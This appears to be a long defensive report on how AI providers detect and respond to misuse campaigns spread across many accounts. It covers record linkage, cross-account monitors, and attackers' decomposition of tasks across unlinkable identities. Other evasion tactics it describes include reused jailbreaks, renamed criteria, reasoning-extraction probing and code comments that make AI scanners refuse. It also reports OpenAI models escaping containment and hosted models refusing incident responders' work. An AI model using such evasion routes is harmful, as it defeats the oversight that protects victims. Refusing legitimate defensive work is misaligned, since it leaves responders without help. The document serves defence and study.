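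Outsiders can't verify the two forum complaints, and an attacker could write the same thing. Providers have confirmed a few mistakes, though these were technical faults. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some users on June 5, 2026. OpenAI has also apologised for a verification error that led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

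### The responders whom the models refused

The best-documented case of blocked defensive work happened during the Hugging Face intrusion. The company's responders first tried to analyse the intruder's recorded actions using leading models behind commercial APIs. Hugging Face said the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

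The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, left Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the investigation of an attack by OpenAI's models. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face to join its private model-evaluation programme, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

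Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that responders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but the refusals did force his team to change tools during an emergency. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves before they need it.

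Verification would have helped only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. Anthropic now aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, but OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access. A provider could give responders temporary access within minutes and review it afterwards, although intruders would certainly try to get this access too.

Attackers may also be able to cause such refusals on purpose. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes how a comment in malicious code can make a defender's AI scanner refuse to continue. A security tool should therefore flag a file for human review when the AI refuses to scan it.

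### Why providers accept some wrongful blocks

Safeguards can affect legitimate security work partly because providers are uncertain what a new model can do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" level of hacking ability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out. It warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them.

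Governments also push providers towards caution. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. A provider may lose permission to sell a model if it helps an intruder, which is a greater risk than losing a customer by wrongly refusing a tester. However, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, used the Hugging Face case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do.

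Providers can also justify a strict default if honest testers can get approval quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who got approval from Anthropic about three hours after being blocked by its safeguards. The newsletter concluded that the block had been right. That is a fair judgement when approval takes three hours, but Anthropic's target for Red Team Access reviews is two weeks, and high demand is making them take even longer.

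How much over-blocking is worthwhile also depends on which other models the attacker could use. If a freely available model can do the task just as well, a refusal barely hinders the attacker and still slows the defender down. If only the best hosted models can do it, a refusal may stop an attack, which makes it easier to justify delaying some honest testers by a few days.

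## Linking many accounts to one operator

To add up the evidence from several accounts, a provider usually needs linkage, the inference that they belong to the same operator.

When linking accounts, a provider may mistakenly split one operator's accounts by treating them as unrelated customers, which divides the evidence among them. It may also merge unrelated customers into one operator, which can put an innocent customer under suspicion for someone else's activity. A provider could avoid splitting by putting all its customers in one group, or avoid merging by never linking any of them, but in practice it has to accept some errors of both kinds.

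Many companies have separate accounts for different teams, so a link between accounts is not evidence of wrongdoing. A provider needs both a link and signs of an attack before it acts.

### Comparing two accounts

Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI providers did. A government office, for example, might need to know which records in two files describe the same person when the files share no ID number. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* traces the idea to a 1946 article by Halbert Dunn. In 1959 Howard Newcombe proposed giving more weight to agreement on uncommon values, and in 1969 Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* turned this into a formal method.

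The method compares two records field by field. For each field, *m* is the probability that the records agree if they describe the same person, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they describe different people. The ratio *m/u* is a likelihood ratio, like the ones for signals, so the ratios for several fields can be multiplied. The method classifies a pair with a high product as a link, a pair with a low product as a non-link, and a pair in between as a "possible link", which a person has to examine. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on the rates of false links and false non-links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for people to check.

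Suppose an operator controls 20 of a provider's million accounts, and the provider has already caught one of them. Of the other 999,999 accounts, 19 are also the operator's, so the odds for an account picked at random are about 1 to 52,600. The provider then compares each account with the one it caught, using three features. (All the figures are invented.)

| Feature | Agrees if the operator is the same | Agrees if the accounts are strangers | Likelihood ratio |
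|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold template (standard instructions and tool definitions) | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000 |
| Payment pattern | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Network | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |

If an account agrees on all three, the odds that it belongs to the operator are

*(1 / 52,600) × 9,000 × 60 × 10 ≈ 100 to 1*

If the template instead comes from a public attack framework that 1% of accounts use, its ratio falls from 9,000 to 90, and the odds fall to about even. The operator's accounts are as similar as before, but more unrelated accounts now share the template. Similarly, in Fellegi and Sunter's method, agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one. Two accounts that share a home internet connection are also much more likely to be related than two that share a large cloud company's IP address.

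Even the rule with the private template would miss most of the operator's accounts, though it would almost never link a stranger's account to the operator. Only 27% of the operator's accounts (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) match the caught account on all three features, so the provider would find about five of the 19. It could find more by accepting weaker matches. If an account has the same template and payment pattern but a different network, the odds are still about 5 to 1 that it belongs to the operator, because the operator's accounts often use different networks.

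Linking accounts is much more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. Here the provider had already caught one of the operator's accounts and could compare other accounts with it. Without that account, it would have to compare all 500 billion pairs of accounts, only 190 of which are pairs of this operator's accounts. About 25,000 pairs of unrelated accounts would match on all three features by chance, along with only about 51 of the operator's pairs.

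Comparing 500 billion pairs would also take a lot of computing. Fellegi and Sunter discuss blocking, which divides records into groups and compares only records in the same group. For example, a provider could compare only accounts that share a template, but it would then miss any pair with different templates.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that strangers' chance matches on different features are independent, but they may not be, because customers of the same reseller can share both a payment pattern and a network. If strangers with the same payment pattern always had the same network too, the two features together would have a ratio of 30 instead of 600, and the odds in the first example would fall from 100:1 to about 5:1.

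A provider can estimate *u* fairly easily by comparing random pairs of accounts, since nearly all such pairs belong to different operators. But it can estimate *m* only from operators it has already caught, who may not be typical.

### Accounts that act in step

An operator can give each account a different payment card and network, but the accounts may still work on the same things at the same times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find accounts by such synchronised behaviour.

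SynchroTrap represents each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the network address the action came from or the page the account liked. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object within a set period, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then calculates the accounts' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matching actions divided by the total number of distinct actions. If one account takes 10 actions in a week, another takes 12, and eight actions from each match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or about 57%.

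The system connects every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of connections form one group, even if the accounts at either end have nothing in common. One wrong connection can therefore merge the accounts of different operators. If a chain has 20 connections, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Facebook reduced this risk by discarding small groups, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious.

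In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other defences had not caught about 1.9 million of the accounts, although two of the five activities SynchroTrap covered had no earlier defence for comparison. The accounts used about 1.2 million network addresses, so blocking a short list of bad addresses would not have stopped them.

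A model provider should not expect the same precision. People seldom like the same pages in the same hour by chance, but software often runs on a schedule, and thousands of unrelated businesses may start their agents at midnight. Synchronized API traffic is therefore weak evidence of a common operator unless the requests share something unusual, such as one particular victim's address.

The campaigns also differ in size, because fake likes are useful only in bulk, whereas an intruder may need just a few accounts, each doing a different job. A minimum of 200 accounts would exclude an operator with 20. SynchroTrap also took hours to process each day's activity, so a similar system would be better for investigating a campaign than for stopping one in progress.

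Cao and colleagues considered attackers who spread their actions out to avoid matching. They proved an upper limit on how many accounts could use one object without detection. For a week divided into hours, their formula gives more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof offers a provider no practical protection, although the real limit may be much lower. They also argue, more usefully, that spreading the work out takes more time or more addresses, both of which cost money.

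### Anthropic's pools of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's most detailed figures on large account pools concern companies that were copying its models rather than hackers. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Chinese AI companies that reached Claude through proxy services. These services create accounts with false identities, fake or stolen cards, and stolen API keys, then sell access to customers Anthropic does not serve.

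Anthropic looks for such accounts using metadata and signs of irregular activity. It tries to attribute them to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. The table shows four of the groups it found. The last column is the reported traffic divided by the number of accounts, so it is only a rough average.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic | Per account per day |
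|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |

A daily limit on each account might have caught Alibaba's traffic, but an account that sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user. Moonshot's use looked unusual only when Anthropic considered all 5,380 of its accounts together.

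Alibaba drew on two main pools of accounts. One had nearly 5,000 accounts and used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These tools make each account harder to trace, but a provider may still notice that thousands of accounts use the same unusual combination of them.

Anthropic says it attributed these campaigns with high confidence. It does not explain the attribution in enough detail for outsiders to check, or publish how often its links are wrong.

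While a provider waits to attribute a whole pool of accounts to one operator, those accounts keep working. A few more days lets a model-copying operator steal more answers, but in an intrusion, a hospital could lose its patient records in that time. A provider should therefore block accounts that are attacking someone as soon as it has enough evidence, even if this makes the operator's other accounts harder to find.

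An identity check can help when a link is plausible but unproven. Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity if they show signs of unauthorised resale or of using Claude from an unsupported country, and accounts that fail lose access. This is much like the clerical review of a "possible link" in Fellegi and Sunter's method, except that the provider asks the customer for more evidence instead of asking a clerk to study the records.

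### Stolen keys and resellers

A provider tends to mistake one operator for several when the operator uses stolen keys. If an intruder uses keys from 20 companies, the accounts belong to 20 different owners with different payment cards and histories. The intruder's requests are also only part of each account's traffic, so the provider has to compare the unusual activity in each account, perhaps one agent run at a time, instead of comparing whole accounts.

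A provider should also limit its response to the part of an account that the attacker used. At Facebook, many of the accounts that SynchroTrap found had innocent owners. In one sample of accounts used to promote malicious apps, only 28.6% were fake, while attackers had taken over 42.9% with malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the group, so the owners' legitimate actions could remain. A model provider should likewise cancel a stolen key and warn the owner rather than ban the company.

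A reseller can send many customers' requests through one account, so a provider may mistake unrelated people for a single operator. Anthropic found a new account, created with a random email address, that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm also used. This helped show who ran the account, but not which customer had sent a particular request.

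Suppose a reseller has 2,000 accounts with the same payment pattern and network, and an intruder rents 20 of them. A provider that linked accounts by those two features would group the intruder with the users of the other 1,980. The private template could separate them. If the provider has caught one of the intruder's accounts, the odds that another account in the pool is also the intruder's start at about 1 to 104. If the two accounts share the private template, the odds rise to about 86 to 1.

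But if the reseller spreads each customer's requests over all 2,000 accounts, none of the accounts belongs to the intruder. Linking accounts then identifies only the reseller, so the provider has to link individual requests or runs to find the intruder.

Some people don't know they are using a reseller. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi model to Claude. These users included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company and someone probably affiliated with the Chinese military. If one of them had been breaking into a network, Anthropic could have correctly traced the accounts to Moonshot and still misidentified who was running the attack.

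Different companies can also share a pool of accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider should therefore record separately who created an account, who is using it, and which activity belongs to the same campaign.

### Monitoring requests across accounts

A provider can also look for related requests without first deciding who owns the accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested a simpler version that covers a single user. It stores up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and gives them to a language model to judge together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the score for separating harmful from harmless cases from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. Large numbers of innocent requests still weakened the detector. The method also relies on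 the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to that user.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 removes that assumption. It works in five steps.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the new request with its conversation history and gives it a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
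3. The system compares this embedding with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. This is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.
4. Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, including those from other accounts, and removes duplicates.
5. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to allow the request.

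The language model is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session. Few requests reach the language model, which is the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic in which agents solved security exercises through separate accounts. They compared it with an ordinary monitor that used the same language model but scored each conversation alone.

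| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that worked across accounts was clearly better, but a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even though the operator might still finish the attack. This generous definition probably partly explains why the ordinary monitor did better here than in the researchers' earlier test, where it caught only 20% of the distributed attacks.

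Even the lowest of these false positive rates is too high for automatic refusals. The tests included at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and attackers are probably much rarer than that in real traffic. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests. Their attacks exposed both kinds of linkage error. Differences in wording could split one attack across neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous material that stayed in a cluster too long could make later harmless requests look suspicious. In response, the researchers changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters at once and give the judge only the most suspicious evidence.

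Testers in the exercise also tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) under different user IDs. As related attempts accumulated across sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag them. A longer history within a single conversation helped only up to a point. Comparing accounts can therefore help a provider even when an operator has not deliberately split a task among them.

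### When the traffic looks the same

Clustering can show that requests are similar, but not that one person receives all the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) shows how much this limits any monitor. It studies harmful tasks that an attacker can divide into pieces, each of which legitimate users also request.

If three accounts each ask for one piece of a program, they could belong to three strangers who use the answers in different products, or to one operator who combines the answers into an attack tool on a private computer. The provider could see the same words, times, account details and order of requests in either case.

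As with testers and intruders who send identical traffic, a monitor has to make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the second world. If it blocks one, it stops the attack but also refuses a legitimate customer in the first world. Reading the model's answers or activations doesn't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

Sun and colleagues also calculated how much protection a provider can get for a given number of false blocks. Their formula assumes that an attacker's request for each piece is indistinguishable from the legitimate requests for it, and that the attacker has one attempt at each piece. The lowest success rate that any defence can then guarantee across all the tasks is

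*attack success = 1 − B/D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. *B* is the average number of these matched legitimate requests that the provider is willing to block in one campaign. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. To find *D*, the provider takes the piece of each task that the fewest legitimate users request, then adds up those numbers.

For example, suppose a task needs three pieces, which 10, 25 and 40 legitimate users also request. Blocking the first piece for everyone stops the task while affecting the fewest legitimate users, so *D* is 10. A provider that accepts an average of two false blocks can do this one time in five, so the attack succeeds 80% of the time (1 − 2/10).

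The researchers built 91 programming tasks to test this. Commercial models refused every complete task, and the attacker's own model could not complete any of them alone, but the protected service would answer the separate pieces. The researchers also collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. *D* was 1,998, so stopping every task would require blocking 17.5% of these legitimate requests. If at most 1% could be blocked, the formula implies that even an ideal defence would let about 94% of attacks succeed.

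They then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matched legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The main comparison used 21 of the tasks, because they had used the others to train and adjust the defences and attacks. The table shows some of the policies, with a hypothetical ideal in the last row.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Matched legitimate requests blocked |
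|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Version of Brown's clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, tracked per account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, tracked across all customers | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

No policy stopped a substantial share of the attacks while staying within both limits. The last three rows show why. A monitor that interpreted every request perfectly did not help when it tracked each account separately, and it caused far too many false blocks when it treated all customers as one. The hypothetical defence in the last row had information on who would receive the answers, and it stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

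The result for the clustering monitor should not count heavily against the original, because Sun and colleagues used a much smaller judge that read only the first 400 characters of the current request. The matched legitimate requests began with a standard introduction, so in almost all of them the excerpt ended before the actual question. This flaw affects the practical comparison but not the mathematical limit.

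A provider can defend itself much better if legitimate customers keep returning under accounts it recognises while the attacker uses new ones, because it can then block the unfamiliar accounts. In the most favourable case, an ideal defence stopped every attack limited to one attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of the matched legitimate requests. But if the attacker can keep trying after a block, its chance of success approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of false blocks.

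### What long agent runs reveal

The limit applies most directly to short, self-contained questions. Each request in Sun and colleagues' tests was for one piece of code that many unrelated people could plausibly want.

When an agent breaks into a company, its requests contain tool results with the names of the company's servers, error messages from the company's software, and perhaps employees' passwords. If agents on two accounts work on the same intrusion, both may mention an internal server that almost nobody outside the company knows about.

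When the same server and password appear in two accounts' requests, it is much more likely that one operator is using both accounts than that two strangers found them independently. Coincidence is still possible, so the two-worlds argument strictly holds. But the formula doesn't reflect this difference in likelihood, because it assumes that the attacker's requests look no different from those of legitimate users.

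Suppose the same recently stolen password appears in 30% of pairs of accounts that one operator uses for an intrusion, but in only one in ten million pairs of strangers. The likelihood ratio is 3 million. In the earlier example, this alone would raise the odds of a link from 1 to 52,600 to about 57 to 1. (These figures are invented, and a common password such as "admin" would be worth very little.)

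Two accounts that send the same password to a provider do not necessarily belong to the same operator. One may belong to an intruder and the other to the victim's incident responders. The password then links both accounts to the same incident, but banning both would harm the victim.

The order of events may help to distinguish accounts working together on an attack from an account used by someone responding to it. If an agent on one account finds a server's software version, and an agent on another starts looking for flaws in that version two minutes later, the second may be using the first one's results. One such case could be a coincidence, but a series of them would be strong evidence that the accounts were working together. A responder is more likely to analyse the whole attack afterwards.

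Experiments by Brown and colleagues partly support this idea. Clustering worked because the fragments of an attack retained subtle features of its overall objective, even when the coordinating model described them as ordinary engineering tasks. But the experiments used short security exercises with a known solution, so they do not show how much a careful operator would reveal during a real intrusion lasting several days, especially if the operator did some of the work on other models.

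The harm from false blocks in real traffic is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues created the matched legitimate requests themselves and did not try to estimate how often real customers make them. Blocking an essential step of an attack does little harm if only three legitimate customers need that step, but far more if 10,000 do. A provider could use its own traffic to find the steps that intruders need but other customers rarely request, and concentrate its safeguards there.

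Evidence from outside the traffic can also reveal a link. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, payment records, limits on the number of requests, and restrictions on how customers can use the answers. Making new accounts harder to open would help against an operator who needs hundreds, but it would do less against stolen keys, which belong to established accounts.

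## How attackers respond to detection

Once a provider starts blocking campaigns, their operators adapt to avoid detection or recover from it. An operator can change its behaviour, for example by working more slowly so that an account looks less suspicious. It can switch to new accounts or stolen keys, which the provider has not yet linked to the evidence it collected about the old ones. Or it can move to a model with weaker safeguards, such as an older model or one on another company's service, where the first provider may not see it.

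Payment fraud is a useful guide to what happens next, because official figures cover more than 20 years of it.

### What happened after chip cards

A thief who copied a card's magnetic stripe could use the copy again and again. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so copied data is nearly useless at a terminal that reads chips. But chips don't protect remote purchases, such as online or phone orders, because nobody inserts the card.

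Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and early 2006. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Other kinds of card fraud therefore fell by about £54 million, and the rise of about £20 million in remote fraud made up less than half of what thieves lost.

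Remote fraud then rose from £212.7 million in 2006 to £328.4 million in 2008, according to PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*. Counterfeit fraud, which chips were supposed to stop, also rose, from £98.6 million to £169.8 million. British cards still had magnetic stripes, and criminals used stolen card details in countries that had not yet switched to chips. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that this fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years.

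Counterfeit fraud fell sharply after more foreign shops and cash machines started accepting chip cards. The table combines these figures with more recent ones from UK Finance.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £610m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m | £365.4m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m |

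Total losses were almost the same in 2025 as in 2008, but people now spend much more by card. Fraud losses were about 14p per £100 spent in 2004, 12p in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025. Fraud shifted elsewhere at first, but over the longer run it fell by more than half relative to spending, though chips were only one of the reasons.

Fraudsters also changed their methods. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases doubled between 2016 and 2025. Some now trick account holders into making the payment themselves. Losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, nearly as much as all card fraud. An attacker can similarly plant instructions for an honest customer's AI agent to follow, as GTG-50020 did with an AI vendor's evaluation system. Checking who owns the account would reveal nothing wrong.

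The United States began switching to chip cards in 2015. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion in a year. Counterfeit fraud alone fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). But remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total rose slightly.

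Growth in online shopping accounts for some of this rise, so thieves changing methods can't explain all of it. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, calculated remote debit-card fraud as a share of remote spending. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, that rate rose by more than 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the two years before the switch and by less than 2 in the two years after.

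One possible reason is that American thieves had little need to move. Hayashi's *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) shows that American counterfeit fraud on the same networks was 9.0 basis points in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021, compared with about 0.1 in France and Australia. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which terminals that could not read chips could still accept. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that total debit-card fraud rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023.

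Which weaknesses remain also depends on who pays for fraud. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* suggests that relatively little was spent on preventing remote fraud because the losses fell on many separate merchants, while banks bore more of the losses from in-person fraud. The victims of a hacking campaign are even more scattered, and most have no influence over the model provider.

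### Detectors against attackers who adjust

Thieves can also keep committing the same kind of fraud but make it look more ordinary. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, simulated this by adding artificial frauds to about a million real bank transactions. Their attacker had a month of the victim's payment history and built a practice detector to test planned payments. If it flagged one, the attacker tried another. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks went undetected, depending on which detector the bank used.

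Knowing more about the bank's system did not help the attacker much unless the attacker knew everything about it. A provider should therefore not rely on keeping a few details of its detector secret. But the result may not fully apply to hacking campaigns, because a thief can choose the size and timing of a payment fairly freely, while an intruder eventually has to enter the victim's network, which is hard to disguise as web design.

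*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes an attack that learns by trial and error how to get payments past a detector. It also notes that human investigators see only a few suspicious payments, so a thief just has to fool the automatic checks. The same is true at a model provider whose staff review only flagged accounts. It is unclear how often real criminals use such methods. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors and noted that confidentiality keeps companies from sharing results.

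Even without such deliberate attacks, detectors get worse as behaviour changes, which researchers call concept drift. These studies do not measure how fast this happens, but suppose a detector catches 90% of campaigns at launch and loses 5% of its remaining detection rate each month. After a year it would catch about 49%, but a provider that still tested it on attacks from the time of launch would measure 90% and miss the decline.

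Legitimate customers also change their behaviour. If more businesses leave agents running overnight, a detector that treats night-time activity as suspicious will flag more innocent customers, even if attackers do nothing new. Retraining the detector helps it adapt to changes by both customers and attackers, but the provider needs recent examples of attacks, and it has the fewest examples of the methods its detector misses.

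### What operators did next

Providers have published few details of what operators do after a ban or refusal. The clearest examples come from companies that were copying Anthropic's models, so they may not be typical of hackers.

Anthropic says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to a second pool and so kept its access.

Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. It started with Anthropic's Fable, but Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. An older model with lighter safeguards can thus give attackers an alternative to a provider's better-protected models.

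Another company changed its behaviour by sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger operation.

Operators outside the AI industry have also worked around a model's objections. A Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the station's staff. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

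Hackers could probably recover quickly from a ban too. If GTG-10007 kept copies of its saved target lists and instructions on its own machines, it could load them into a new account and continue with little progress lost.

### The market in replacement accounts

An operator who loses an account can buy access to another. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found resellers offering AI access at 70 to 90% below subscription prices. One reseller pooled accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charged 5 to 15% of the official price per token. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Another reseller said it used credits meant for start-ups.

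The more sophisticated resellers can switch customers between accounts and providers, so a ban may barely interrupt a customer's work. Some also offer support to customers who lose access.

Attackers also use stolen accounts. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and found dozens of valid API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. One victim of AI account theft received a $25,000 bill, and another's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

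Resellers also buy stolen keys from brokers and replace them as they run out, according to Anthropic. In one scheme, malware stayed on the victims' computers and sent the attackers new login details after the victims reset the old ones. Cancelling a stolen key is therefore only a temporary fix unless the owner also cleans the infected machine.

Buyers take risks as well. One seller offered Okta's researchers an account with an AI video service for $40, claiming it would last longer than a stolen one, but the offer was a scam. A group called GTG-50021 sold cheap "Claude" access, but secretly used a different model and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials. A reseller can also read everything that passes through its service, including an intruder's plans and stolen passwords.

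Okta recommends that providers make new accounts more expensive to create by requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. It has not yet seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters may not have needed to get around it yet.

### When to block and what to reveal

When a provider acts against a hacking campaign, the operator learns something from the action and adapts, and the provider then has to find the operator again. A response that works well today can therefore make the next campaign harder to detect.

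| Choice | Gain for the provider | What the operator learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at once | Stops the known activity | Something about this account gave it away | Its other accounts become harder to find |
| Watch, then remove the network | Finds more accounts and victims | Little until the end | The attack continues in the meantime |
| Explain a refusal | Honest users can correct a mistake | What to disguise | The next attempt gets through |
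| Refuse without a reason | Hides what triggered the refusal | Only that the request failed | Honest users are left guessing |
| Publish indicators | Victims can search for the attacker | Which servers and tools to replace | The operator disappears before the provider finds the rest |
| Withhold indicators | The operator may keep using known servers | Nothing | Victims don't find out |

Suppose a provider takes five days to find an operator's accounts, and the operator takes one day to replace them. If the provider blocks them immediately, the operator is active for five days out of every six, or 83% of the time. If the provider instead watches for ten more days, then removes enough of the operator's network to keep the operator away for 30 days, the operator is active for 15 days out of every 45, or 33% of the time.

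But if the operator returns after only three days, it is active for 15 days out of every 18, which is 83% again. In general, waiting reduces the time an operator is active only if

*R / r > (s + T) / s*

where *s* is the time the provider takes to find the operator, *T* is the extra time it spends watching, *r* is how long an immediate block keeps the operator away, and *R* is how long the larger removal does. In this example, the larger removal has to keep the operator away more than three times as long. Alibaba's quick return suggests that this can be difficult even when the provider removes thousands of accounts.

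The formula also assumes that an attacker does equal harm on every active day, which is roughly true of model copying but not of an intrusion. In one of the GTG-50014 cases, the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ten-day wait would have been indefensible.

A provider that recognises an attack on a real victim should block it immediately and then continue investigating, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Watching an account without closing it is easier to justify when the account shows only early preparation, or when the provider can block each dangerous step. Even then, the provider needs a deadline for ending the observation and should warn any victim it can identify.

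Whether a provider should explain its refusals is less clear. An explanation can help an operator, as the radio station case shows, but the operator can also learn without one. The company that sent Claude 12,000 requests needed to know only which ones worked. If one technique in 1,000 succeeds, trying 12,000 will find about 12 that do. However, thousands of failed variations on the same request also give the provider good evidence that someone is testing its safeguards.

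A reasonable compromise is to name the general category, as OpenAI does with its "cyber_policy" error, without revealing which signal caused the refusal. Carminati and colleagues found that partial knowledge helped attackers little, which gives this some support, though their detectors worked on bank payments. A provider could also ban accounts in batches, some days after the activity that exposed them, so that operators can't easily tell what it was. Like any other wait, this gives attackers more time to act, so it suits spam or model copying better than intrusions.

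Providers can also publish some evidence and keep the rest private. When Anthropic exposed a network of fake dating apps, it published the operator's domains and network addresses. It shared the publishers' app-store identities only with Apple and Google.

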